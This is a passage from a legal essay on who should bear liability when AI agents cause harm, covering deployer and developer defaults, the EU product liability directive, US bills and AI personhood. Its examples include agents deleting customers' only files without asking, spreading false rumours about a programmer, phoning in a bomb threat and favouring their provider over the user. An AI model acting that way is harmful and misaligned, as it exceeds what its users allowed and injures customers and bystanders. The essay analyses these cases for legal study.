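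For the print shop, the test would be whether a reasonable clerk would have deleted the only copies of a customer's work without asking. One would not have, so the shop would be liable no matter how carefully it chose the agent.

Ayres and Balkin do not always go that far. They also write that holding AI to objective standards means holding the people who use it to reasonable care. On that reading, the court would apply ordinary negligence and ask whether the shop behaved reasonably, and a careful shop would owe nothing. In their example, a language model invents a list of crimes that someone never committed. They compare the model to a defective product rather than a careless journalist, so a court would judge its designers. Their essay offers a good answer to O'Keefe's objection only if a court chooses the stricter reading.

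Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes a numerical standard under which an AI would be negligent if it caused injuries more often than the combined average for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose human drivers have four accidents per million miles and existing self-driving cars have two. While humans drive 90% of the miles, the combined rate is 3.8, so a new system with three accidents per million miles passes. Once AI drives 90% of the miles, the combined rate falls to 2.2 and the same system fails. This works for cars because people count accidents and miles, but nobody has comparable figures for office agents that handle customers' folders. A system with a good average would also never count as negligent, even in a crash that any human driver would have avoided.

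For wrongs that require intent, such as fraud, Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026) would instead have courts weigh several factors before treating an AI's conduct as intentional. Neither proposal requires making the AI a legal person.

Even with a standard of conduct, a deployer could argue that the agent had left its job for what lawyers call a frolic, as when an employee drives the company van to a friend's house. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares a frolic to autonomous drift, in which an agent takes a path that its user neither chose nor expected. If courts accepted the comparison too readily, deployers could again use the agent's autonomy as a defence. But a driver on a frolic is pursuing a private purpose, whereas the agents in the PocketOS and Hugging Face incidents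 were still pursuing their assigned tasks. This part of Ferguson's claim is sound, and it is a good reason to treat such acts as part of the job.

If the Taskforce is right about vicarious liability, this version of a deployer default would need legislation in England. Some victims can claim on other grounds. Whittaker reports that a business will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation if it presented a chatbot as communicating on its behalf.

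### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Another proposal compares the agent to an animal, which can cause harm without being a legal person or an employee. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) is an interview with Jordi Weinstock, a Harvard law lecturer who developed the idea with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph. The proposal sorts AI agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how far a responsible party controls them.

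| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Clear owner | Pomeranian, such as Air Canada's chatbot | Pitbull, such as a military AI system |
| No clear owner | Fox, such as an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | Wolf, such as an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

In this scheme, an agent's danger depends partly on what it can access. Weinstock says an agent with access to money is much more dangerous than one without. Connecting a chatbot to a bank account is like turning a Pomeranian into a pitbull, which no dog owner can do. This supports a stricter rule for deployers who grant more access. Such a rule is more precise than strict liability for all AI, which *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticises for treating every user of AI like a lion tamer.

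Old rules about dog bites also suggest how to treat warnings. Traditionally, an owner was strictly liable for a bite only if they knew or had reason to know that the dog was dangerous, although many American states now hold owners liable for the first bite too. An AI agent complicates this because thousands of shops may use the same model. If it deletes a customer's files in one shop, every other shop has some reason to distrust it, but they can act on that warning only if somebody tells them about it.

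The proposal's main contribution is to address agents with no known owner. Some may be strays that somebody set running and forgot. Weinstock also expects agents to create other agents, in chains too long for anyone to trace the last one back to a person. Placing fault on the deployer by default does not help a victim who cannot find the deployer. His practical remedy is identification, the equivalent of a dog collar. A bank's website could refuse entry to any agent that does not identify its owner, and a shop could let such agents browse but not buy.

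Weinstock sometimes treats an unknown owner as if there were no owner. Somebody presumably started the agent that spread rumours about the programmer, and an identifier linking the agent to its owner would help the programmer find that person. Agents that really have no owner would need different rules, because there would be nobody to trace.

### A bank, a shop and a student

The four premises do not apply equally to all deployers, who might include a bank whose agent freezes accounts for suspected fraud, a small hardware shop that rents a chatbot for its website, and a student with a personal agent on their phone.

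| Premise | Bank | Hardware shop | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose the system | Yes, after testing several | Yes, mostly on price and advertising | Yes, perhaps with one tap |
| It gave the system access | Yes, and it can set detailed limits | Yes, to its customers | Yes, perhaps to everything on the phone |
| It profits | Yes | Slightly | Only in convenience |
| The victim can identify it | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

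Suppose the bank's agent wrongly freezes a builder's account on payday, and the builder loses a contract because the workers walk out. The bank should pay first, because it can test the agent on old cases, keep logs, have staff review a freeze within the hour, and negotiate with the developer over who bears the losses. Where a bank manages a client's money as a fiduciary, and so must put the client's interests first, Ayres and Balkin would require the highest standard of care from its AI as well. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that British policymakers are already asking how financial rules should work as firms give AI more autonomy. Those rules can make named senior managers personally accountable.

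The hardware shop is a harder case because its owner cannot inspect or retrain its chatbot. A customer asks the chatbot whether a gas heater is safe in a closed porch, is told that it is, and is hospitalised with carbon monoxide poisoning. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's view that a business can't avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot gave false information. But if the customer has to prove negligence, the owner may have a defence, having limited the chatbot to prices and opening hours, tested it with awkward questions, and referred safety questions to staff. An owner who did none of this was careless, even without any technical knowledge.

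If the owner did all of it and the chatbot answered anyway, a rule that holds the deployer liable by default would still make the shop pay first. That is fair to the customer, who trusted the shop and has never heard of the chatbot's maker, but it is fair to the shop only if the shop can then recover the money.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) repeats Zittrain's example of a student who asks an agent how to avoid a boring class, after which the agent phones in a bomb threat. The reasons for holding a deployer liable apply least to this student. The student chose the agent and let it make calls, but many people buy a personal agent to make calls. The school probably could not collect the cost of an evacuation from the student, and liability without fault would bankrupt some people for making an ordinary request to a popular product.

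Sometimes the owner is the victim. In another of Zittrain's examples, an agent gets into a bidding war and pays far more than its user wanted. *AI Agents and the Law* warns that an agent might serve the company that provides it instead of the user, for instance by steering them towards a worse deal. In that case it makes little sense to call the user the principal. Schneier asks whether Visa, which is building personal agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for purchases that customers did not want.

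British law already shields users of self-driving cars from liability when they have no effective control over the vehicle, and shifts responsibility towards the companies that make the vehicle and its software, according to interface, a European think tank. The student had more control than a passenger, because they wrote the request and connected the accounts. A sensible rule might hold private users liable for what they asked for and for risks they plainly ignored, and place the remaining losses on the company that provides the agent. Someone who downloads a model, removes its safeguards and runs it from a home computer has no provider to share the blame.

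### Small deployers and automatic updates

The hardware shop's main problem is recovering the money from the chatbot's provider. Suppose the shop pays $40 a month for the chatbot, and the contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees. If the poisoned customer wins $60,000, the shop recovers $480 and bears the other $59,520. The contract leaves the shop with nearly all of a loss that the liability rule only required it to pay first. If the shop goes bankrupt instead, the customer bears most of the loss. A rule that makes small businesses liable by default as deployers therefore needs either insurance or a limit on such contract terms. Insurance may not be simple to arrange. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that reveals its owner's working patterns and client work to another agent, a loss that could fall under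 professional liability or cyber insurance.

The shop also knows less than the provider. If the chatbot has given dangerous advice to customers of 50 other shops, the provider may have 50 complaints on file while the hardware shop has none. Selbst's point about secrecy therefore also counts against the deployer default, which punishes shops for failing to act on warnings they never received. But he writes that if liability simply moved to the manufacturer, people could disclaim their duties of care "by buying a fancier computer", which is a reason not to let shops off entirely.

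Unlike a dog breeder, a developer can change its product after the sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a campaign group's proposal for state legislation, argues that the companies building the most powerful models alone control the design choices yet face the least accountability. This is largely true of the chatbot's answers, but it overlooks how much a deployer can prevent by limiting access. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce thinks software updates could help establish that an application's developer owes a duty of care. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that the Taskforce considers developers more likely to be liable the more a system does without human involvement. Holding the deployer at fault by default is therefore hardest to defend for the most autonomous agents, unless the deployer chose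 to give them dangerous access.

Suppose the hardware shop tested the chatbot in March and it refused to answer questions about gas heaters. The provider updated the model in June, and the customer was poisoned in July. The shop ran careful tests, but only on the earlier version. It should be able to shift the loss to the provider, but it may be unable to prove that the update caused the harm, because only the provider still has the old version. A fair default would let the shop rely on its March records and the date of the update, and require the provider to prove that the old version would have given the same answer.

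## Fault placed on the developer

The customer who trusted the chatbot about the gas heater could sue the chatbot's provider instead of the hardware shop. A default that places fault on the developer would make this the normal route. Unlike the shop, the developer ran the tests, hears about problems from every shop, and can correct the product for all of them at once.

Lawmakers who favour this default usually start from product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Victims do not need to have bought anything from the manufacturer or, at least in theory, to prove that anyone was careless. They must still prove a defect, which is harder with a chatbot than with a heater.

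### Three kinds of defect

American courts generally recognise three kinds of defect. One is a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the maker's own design. If one heater in 10,000 leaves the factory with a cracked valve, that heater is defective, no matter how careful the inspectors were.

A design defect affects every unit, because the plan itself is unsafe. States use different tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk–utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, and the claimant usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design. If a $5 sensor would shut the heater off before the air became dangerous, a heater without one is probably defective.

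Failure to warn means selling a product without adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger, for example a heater with no label telling people not to use it in a closed space.

Product liability is less strict than its reputation suggests. When a court asks whether a sensible maker would have added a sensor or a label, it comes very close to asking whether the maker was negligent. Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects.

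### Whether a wrong answer is a defect

Suppose 10,000 people ask the chatbot whether the heater is safe in a closed porch. The chatbot correctly tells 9,990 of them that the heater is unsafe there, but tells the other ten, including the customer, that it is safe.

The customer's lawyer might call the wrong answer a manufacturing defect. The same software ran in all 10,000 conversations, and language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the ten wrong answers didn't come from a malfunction. Whether they were defects depends on what counts as the "design", which isn't obvious. If the design is the trained model, the wrong answers were a normal result of it. If the design is the provider's aim of giving accurate answers, all ten departed from it, and the provider is strictly liable for every mistake its chatbot makes.

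Under the consumer expectations test, the plaintiff's lawyer can argue that nobody expects a hardware shop's AI assistant to recommend something deadly. The provider will point to the notice under the chat box that AI can make mistakes. The test is also hard to apply because ordinary people have no settled idea of how many mistakes are normal.

Under the risk–utility test, the lawyer needs an alternative design. A chatbot that refused every question about gas would have protected the customer, but 9,990 other people would have lost a correct warning. If just 11 of the 10,000 had then used the heater indoors, refusing would have done more harm than answering. A better alternative is a chatbot that displays the heater maker's safety instructions whenever someone asks about gas. This would keep the 9,990 correct warnings and remove the ten errors.

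The customer has a good claim if someone can identify a specific fix. If the only fix is a better model, the customer's lawyer has to show that more training would have corrected this answer without making others worse, and only the developer can run that experiment. A failure-to-warn claim is also weak, because the provider did warn people, though a notice that AI can make mistakes does not tell them which answers to distrust.

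### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes some of this easier. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive it replaces still governs earlier products. The original cutoff was 9 December, the date given in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.

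Lawyers used to argue about whether software was a product. The new definition of a product explicitly includes software, and DataGuidance, a legal research service, notes that the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

The directive's single test for a defect is whether the product lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses, labels and instructions, and any ability to keep learning after the sale. A notice about mistakes is therefore relevant but not decisive. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, so judges will have to decide whether ten wrong answers in 10,000 is too many.

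The manufacturer is liable first. A company that presents itself as the maker by putting its own name on a product counts as a manufacturer, which could include a hardware shop that gives the chatbot the shop's name and hides the provider's. The maker of a defective component is liable too, so the customer could also claim against the laboratory if its model made the chatbot defective. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor is not normally liable, but it can become liable if the victim asks who supplied the product and it doesn't name anyone within a month.

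Each liable company owes the victim the whole sum, and one that has paid can seek recourse against the others. None of them can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

An ordinary deployer is not on the list, but it joins as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where safety rules do not set their own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the hazard or increases the risk.

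The print shop probably meets neither condition if it fine-tunes its agent on old orders to recognise paper sizes, but the hardware shop meets both if it retrains its chatbot to recommend painkiller doses. If the provider authorised the retraining, however, the change was within its control and it remains responsible. A deployer that did become a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not changed.

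### Evidence and presumptions

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. To help, the European Union lets a victim with a plausible claim ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. They can also require a company to present the evidence in an understandable form, since it may otherwise be a large volume of raw logs.

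The provider's file of complaints from other shops would be the most valuable document for the poisoned customer. If the provider refuses to hand it over, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. There are four other presumptions, and the defendant may rebut any of them. The directive does not specify how, so the last column gives likely examples.

| What the victim shows | What the court presumes | How the defendant might rebut it |
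|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Other proof that the product was safe enough |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | With difficulty, since missing legally required safety is itself a defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | Evidence that a hacker, and not a flaw in the product, caused the failure |
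| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | Evidence of another cause, such as a blocked chimney |
| Proof is excessively difficult, even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both | Test results, or evidence of another cause |

The last presumption will probably matter most for AI, because the directive lists technical complexity as a reason why proof may be too difficult. It does not define "likely". The word must mean something less than ordinary proof, or the presumption would be useless. National courts may well require different levels of proof.

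The presumption about malfunctions is less helpful than it looks, because a chatbot can give dangerous advice without malfunctioning as obviously as one that answers in gibberish. The advice may come in a clear and friendly paragraph that differs from the chatbot's usual answers only in being wrong.

European judges had already begun to relax the burden of proof. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, in which the EU's top court held that a device could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, even if nobody had shown a fault in that device. The same reasoning would suit an AI model that thousands of shops use, provided someone knows its failure rate.

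### How a developer can still escape

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. But this defence fails if the defect was caused by a software update within the manufacturer's control, or by the manufacturer's failure to supply an update needed for safety. In the hardware shop's case, the provider updated the model in June and the customer was poisoned in July, so the customer would not have to prove what the March version would have said.

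The more important exception frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, either at the time of sale or while it still controlled the product. A developer could use this to revive a version of the autonomy defence, by arguing that no test could have revealed what its agent would do.

The defence is narrow, though. It fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the developer didn't know about it. As long as the developer controls updates, it also has to keep up with new knowledge, so an incident that one laboratory publishes in April can defeat another's defence in July. Much will depend on which description of the defect the court accepts. The developer will want to define it narrowly, as this agent's plan to delete these folders, while the victim will define it as a tendency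 to delete things without asking, which the whole industry knows about. Member states may also remove the defence, but new exceptions must be limited to particular kinds of product and serve the public interest.

### Who is left out

The photographer would get nothing under the directive. It compensates people for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), for damaged property, and for destroyed or corrupted data. But it excludes data used for professional purposes, and the pictures were for a book. The exclusion for physical property is narrower, covering only property used *exclusively* for work, so if the agent had destroyed a camera that the photographer also took on holiday, the photographer could have claimed for it.

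Companies cannot claim for their own losses under the directive, so it would not cover PocketOS or its car rental customers. It would not cover Jake Moffatt's overpriced ticket either, because his loss was purely financial. Damage to reputation is also excluded. The directive mainly covers injuries and damage to household property, while many of the incidents people now associate with AI agents involve business data and money. Victims with those losses must use national contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

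A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed by the European Commission in September 2022, would have helped some of them. It covered claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The photographer in an EU country therefore still has to prove every step of a negligence claim under ordinary national rules.

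Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the product directive into national law, and they may not make it stricter or milder except where it allows them. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. The deadline matters because a victim generally cannot use a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses it, judges there can only interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

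### Whether AI is a product in American courts

American judges have no such definition to rely on. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after eating mushrooms they had identified with an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the book's ideas were not a product, so its publisher was not strictly liable. The court suggested, however, that faulty software might be treated differently. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

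In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, by contrast, a court let most of a case against a developer go ahead. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a role-playing chatbot, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who she said had become dependent on it. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed a product liability claim, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. She treated the app as a product where the claim concerned defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks, but not where it concerned the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also allowed a negligence claim, which the newsletter fathomai says was based on the allegation that the developers knew of the risks when they released the chatbot.

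Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. A month earlier, Bexis (2025) pointed out on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers that no court had yet held anyone liable in the chatbot cases. The Florida verdict against Tesla over its Autopilot system is a poor guide to these cases, because nobody doubts that a car is a product.

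Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas is hard to apply to the gas heater. The dangerous sentence is an idea, like the error in the mushroom book, but it reached the customer because the chatbot had no safeguard for questions about gas. A sensible lawyer would sue over the missing safeguard, and a chatbot with that safeguard is also the alternative design the customer needs for the risk–utility test.

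### The AI LEAD Act

Politicians of both parties like the idea of making developers pay. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". Bessent thinks existing law is enough. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found that few precedents settle who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer has to be.

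The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would write product liability for AI into federal law. A victim could win by proving careless design, careless warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. For a defective condition, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care".

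The bill's drafting leaves unclear how strict this liability is. A victim who alleges a defective design must prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The clause that imposes this requirement refers to unreasonably dangerous products, which is the language of strict liability, but it cross-references the careless-design claim. If the requirement applies only to careless design, victims would avoid it by suing under strict liability instead. Bexis also notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, the one category in which liability has always been truly strict.

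Two of the bill's definitions favour victims. "Design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a developer could not claim that its agent's strange plan was not part of the design. "Harm" includes financial and reputational injury, which the EU left out. But only individuals and government lawyers may bring cases, so PocketOS apparently could not sue, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses.

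Under this bill, deployers are liable as developers only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. On a deployer's request, the court must dismiss it from the case if the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay, and the deployer neither modified nor misused the system. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer owes whatever the developer would have owed.

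For example, the poisoned customer sues both the hardware shop and the provider for $60,000. If the provider is a solvent American company, the shop leaves the case. If it is a foreign company that the court has no power over, the shop owes the $60,000 and can try to recover it from the provider. The bill would ban contract terms that unreasonably limit the developer's liability, so the provider could probably not rely on the clause that capped recovery at $480, one year's fees. But the shop would still have to pursue a company that the court could not bring before it. To reduce that problem, the bill would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can accept lawsuits on their behalf.

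Pearson (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, would go further for end users of AI and shield them from negligence claims, because the technology is so complex and unpredictable. That is reasonable for the answer about the heater but not for the missing backup at the print shop. The AI LEAD Act has the same weakness, since it does not hold a careless deployer liable if the deployer neither changed nor misused the system. The photographer could still sue the shop for negligence under state law, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

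Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* raises the further objection that the bill would apply to every suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Developers might therefore have to pay under rules that did not exist when they made their decisions.

### When reasonable care is not enough

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for people who never dealt with an AI agent's developer, such as the photographer, to sue that developer. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Under the Hawley–Murphy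 bill, reasonable safeguards would be enough to avoid responsibility.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents harm outsiders. Negligence is inadequate for compensating those outsiders, because they bear all the risk that remains after everyone has been careful. The CLAIM draft would move that risk to the developer.

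The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, is stricter still but covers far fewer cases. It would classify developing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts have long classified blasting with explosives. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and the developer could not argue in its defence that the model acted autonomously, "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". California's AB 316 also bars the autonomy defence, but it still allows arguments about foreseeability, which the model bill mostly rules out.

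The bill applies only to models that could cause a catastrophe, from developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. The harm must also be catastrophic: at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Most of these totals can build up over 12 months and across all of a developer's models, so 100 deaths in separate accidents within a year would count.

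The bill exempts deployers, users and universities, though other laws still apply to them. It also voids any contract that makes a customer cover the developer's liability under the bill. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute defends the bill's strictness mainly by arguing that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because the design choices are kept inside a few laboratories.

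That is an argument for opening developers' work to scrutiny at least as much as for abolishing the need to prove a defect. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) responds to the same secrecy by proposing detailed safety documentation, borrowing from fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software. The institute's own second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), takes this approach for smaller harms. It keeps the defect test but requires developers to store test results and logs for six years, and a court may presume that missing records would have hurt the developer's case. It also tells courts to consider whether people could realistically have stopped the system in time, so an override button that nobody could have used would not shield the developer from liability. This is a useful protection for operators in the position of Uber's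 safety driver.

The table applies the three texts to losses like those already described. "Covered" means that the victim may claim. In the first two columns, the victim still has to prove a defect or another ground for liability.

| Loss | EU directive | AI LEAD Act | Catastrophic harm bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer poisoned after a chatbot's advice | Covered | Covered | Too small |
| A photographer's pictures for a book | Excluded as professional data | Covered | Too small |
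| A doctor's reputation after a false report of a conviction | Excluded | Covered | Too small |
| A car rental firm's lost bookings | Excluded | The firm apparently cannot sue | Too small |
| An AI attack that shuts down a state's power grid | Covered for injuries and private property | Covered for individuals | Covered without proof of a defect |

### Uses the developer cannot see

Developers object that they should not be liable for harm from uses they never chose. A laboratory that sells access to a general-purpose model does not know, for example, that a hardware shop is using it to answer questions about porches.

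Product law already limits this. Courts in the EU look at reasonably foreseeable use, and the AI LEAD Act covers use or misuse "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". It is enough that people will obviously ask a hardware shop's chatbot about safety, even if nobody at the laboratory imagined this porch. Under the EU rules, the laboratory, as a component maker, can also avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished chatbot or from the chatbot maker's instructions.

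The objection is much stronger when the deployer controls the danger. The software company that built the print shop's agent could not see that the shop had no backups. If the company always pays, shops have less reason to spend money on backups, and careful shops pay higher prices to cover careless ones. The company could require backups in its contract or build them into the agent, and making developers liable by default would encourage it to do so. But it could not check every server, so it needs a way to recover money from a shop that ignored the requirement. Under the EU directive, the victim collects in full from the manufacturer even if somebody else contributed to the damage, and national law can let the manufacturer then pursue that person.

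### Models that nobody controls after release

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot then update or switch off those copies. Much of the argument for placing fault on the developer by default depends on continuing control, which the developer does not have in this case.

In the EU, judges assess a product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control, so the maker of an open-weight model has no duty to correct copies it cannot reach. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a business. A company that gives its weights away to win customers may not qualify, because supplying something for free can still be a commercial activity.

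The Future of Life Institute would instead hold the developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes during the five years after release, including those involving altered versions of the model. Its product liability bill would let a developer blame whoever altered the model, unless the developer should have known that the release would make the change possible. Removing the safeguards is such a change, because people routinely do it to open models.

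This is harsh, since the developer is liable for what a stranger did. The best defence is that a release cannot be undone, so the developer has to take all its care beforehand, and a company that knows this will test the model without its safeguards before publishing it. Such liability seems right for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but would be wrong for a small model that writes product descriptions, which the bill's high thresholds exclude. The choice of five years is harder to justify, because a dangerous model does not become safe in that time, although other models will probably be able to do the same things by then.

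### The fear of losing useful products

The newsletter fathomai cautions that even a duty of reasonable care could hamper innovation without making society much safer. Strict liability might hamper it more. The Institute for Law & AI replies with the standard economic argument that companies do too much of an activity when other people bear its risks, so making developers pay for the harm they cause only corrects the price to include those risks.

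The reply is incomplete, because a developer may not collect the full benefit of its product either. Suppose wrong diagnoses at a hospital injure 100 patients a year, 40 of whom can prove that a doctor was careless. If each injury costs $50,000, the hospital pays $2 million. An AI tool reduces the injuries to 60, but its developer is liable for all of them and pays $3 million. Patients are much better off, but total liability has risen by half. The developer will try to add the $3 million to its price, and the hospital, which saves only $2 million in claims, may keep using its doctors, so 100 patients a year would still be injured.

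The defect test would prevent that, since a court could find that a tool that makes fewer errors than doctors is not defective. But then the 60 patients would get no compensation, which is the problem Selbst identified with negligence. A legislature could avoid both results by imposing strict liability for every wrong diagnosis, whether a doctor or a machine made it. The hospital would then owe $5 million without the tool, so it would have a strong reason to buy it. No American legislature is likely to impose that rule on doctors soon. Until one does, strict liability for AI alone will discourage some products safer than what they replace.

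Limiting strict liability to catastrophes, as the Future of Life Institute proposes, avoids most of this trouble, because an ordinary diagnostic tool will rarely reach the thresholds. But the rule then does not help the photographer or the poisoned customer.

Some legislators want to limit developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would free the developer of a frontier model from liability for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Under the bill, a developer could publish both documents, carelessly fail to follow the protocol, and owe the victims nothing. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a federal discussion draft from March 2026 would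 instead impose liability and a duty to prevent foreseeable harm on both developers and deployers, and would move the regulation of AI towards product liability.

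## Fault placed on the AI system itself

Lawmakers who want neither the deployer nor the developer to pay first could place fault on the AI system itself. People who suggest this often conflate three ideas: that the system is morally responsible and deserves blame, that it should be a legal person whom victims can sue, and that it should have a fund or insurance policy that pays victims even if nobody was at fault. A legislature could adopt any one of these without the others.

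Suppose the print shop's agent has a $50,000 fund, and this time it deletes the work of four photographers, who lose $100,000 each. The fund covers an eighth of the $400,000 loss, and somebody has to bear the other $350,000.

### If the agent deserves blame

Matthias and Sparrow thought that a machine cannot be responsible for what it does. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) reach a similar view of personhood, arguing that an entity needs the right kind of consciousness to deserve human-like rights and that current neural networks probably have none. They think even a conscious system would be a poor candidate for such rights, partly because today's systems increasingly work as swarms.

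Who is right makes no difference to the photographers. Even if everyone agreed that the agent was guilty, it would have no legal duty to pay, and the fund would pay nothing. The ordinary rules would govern the whole $400,000, so the shop or the software company would pay if a court found it liable, and otherwise the photographers would bear the loss.

Legal personhood doesn't depend on moral responsibility either. A company has no conscience, and courts order companies to pay every day.

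### The European Parliament's electronic persons

The best-known proposal to give robots legal personhood is one sub-paragraph of the European Parliament's 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. The Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, "in the long run", making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

The resolution was not law, and the sub-paragraph was the last of six options. The other five were about insurance and compensation funds. Parliament also wrote that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human, not a robot. Its description of a smart robot included some kind of physical body, so the print shop's agent, which is only software, would probably not have qualified.

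In 2018 a group of specialists sent the European Commission an open letter opposing legal personality for AI systems. A year later, experts advising the Commission concluded that it was unnecessary for the purposes of liability. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a critical assessment of their work, objects to this "radical exclusion". By 2020 the European Parliament had changed its mind. Its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) called legal personality unnecessary because harm involving AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. It proposed making the operators of AI systems jointly and severally liable instead. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

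The Law Commission has since reopened the question of legal personhood for AI in England and Wales, but has made no recommendation. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that current systems may not be advanced enough to justify personhood, but that it may need discussing now in case much more advanced systems arrive soon.

Kentucky may join the American states that have banned AI personhood. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a bill by Democratic state representative Adrielle Camuel that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability. A state that bans AI personhood can still have a fund. Idaho, which has such a ban, could require every AI agent to carry insurance.

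### A defendant with nothing to lose

In *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied to the 2017 resolution. They accept that a legislature could make a machine a legal person, but they object that people would use such a legal person to avoid liability.

One warning comes from the International Tin Council, a body with its own legal personality through which a group of states tried to control the tin market. When the price of tin collapsed in the 1980s, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but the English courts held that the creditors had dealt with the Council, not its members.

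An AI person could do the same for the print shop. The photographers would win a $400,000 judgment against the agent but collect only $12,500 each, and they would bear the remaining $350,000 themselves. The shop's owner could then buy another agent. Bryson and her colleagues point out that the law has other ways to hold an insolvent human accountable, from an apology to prison, but they see no effective way to hold a robot accountable once its money is gone.

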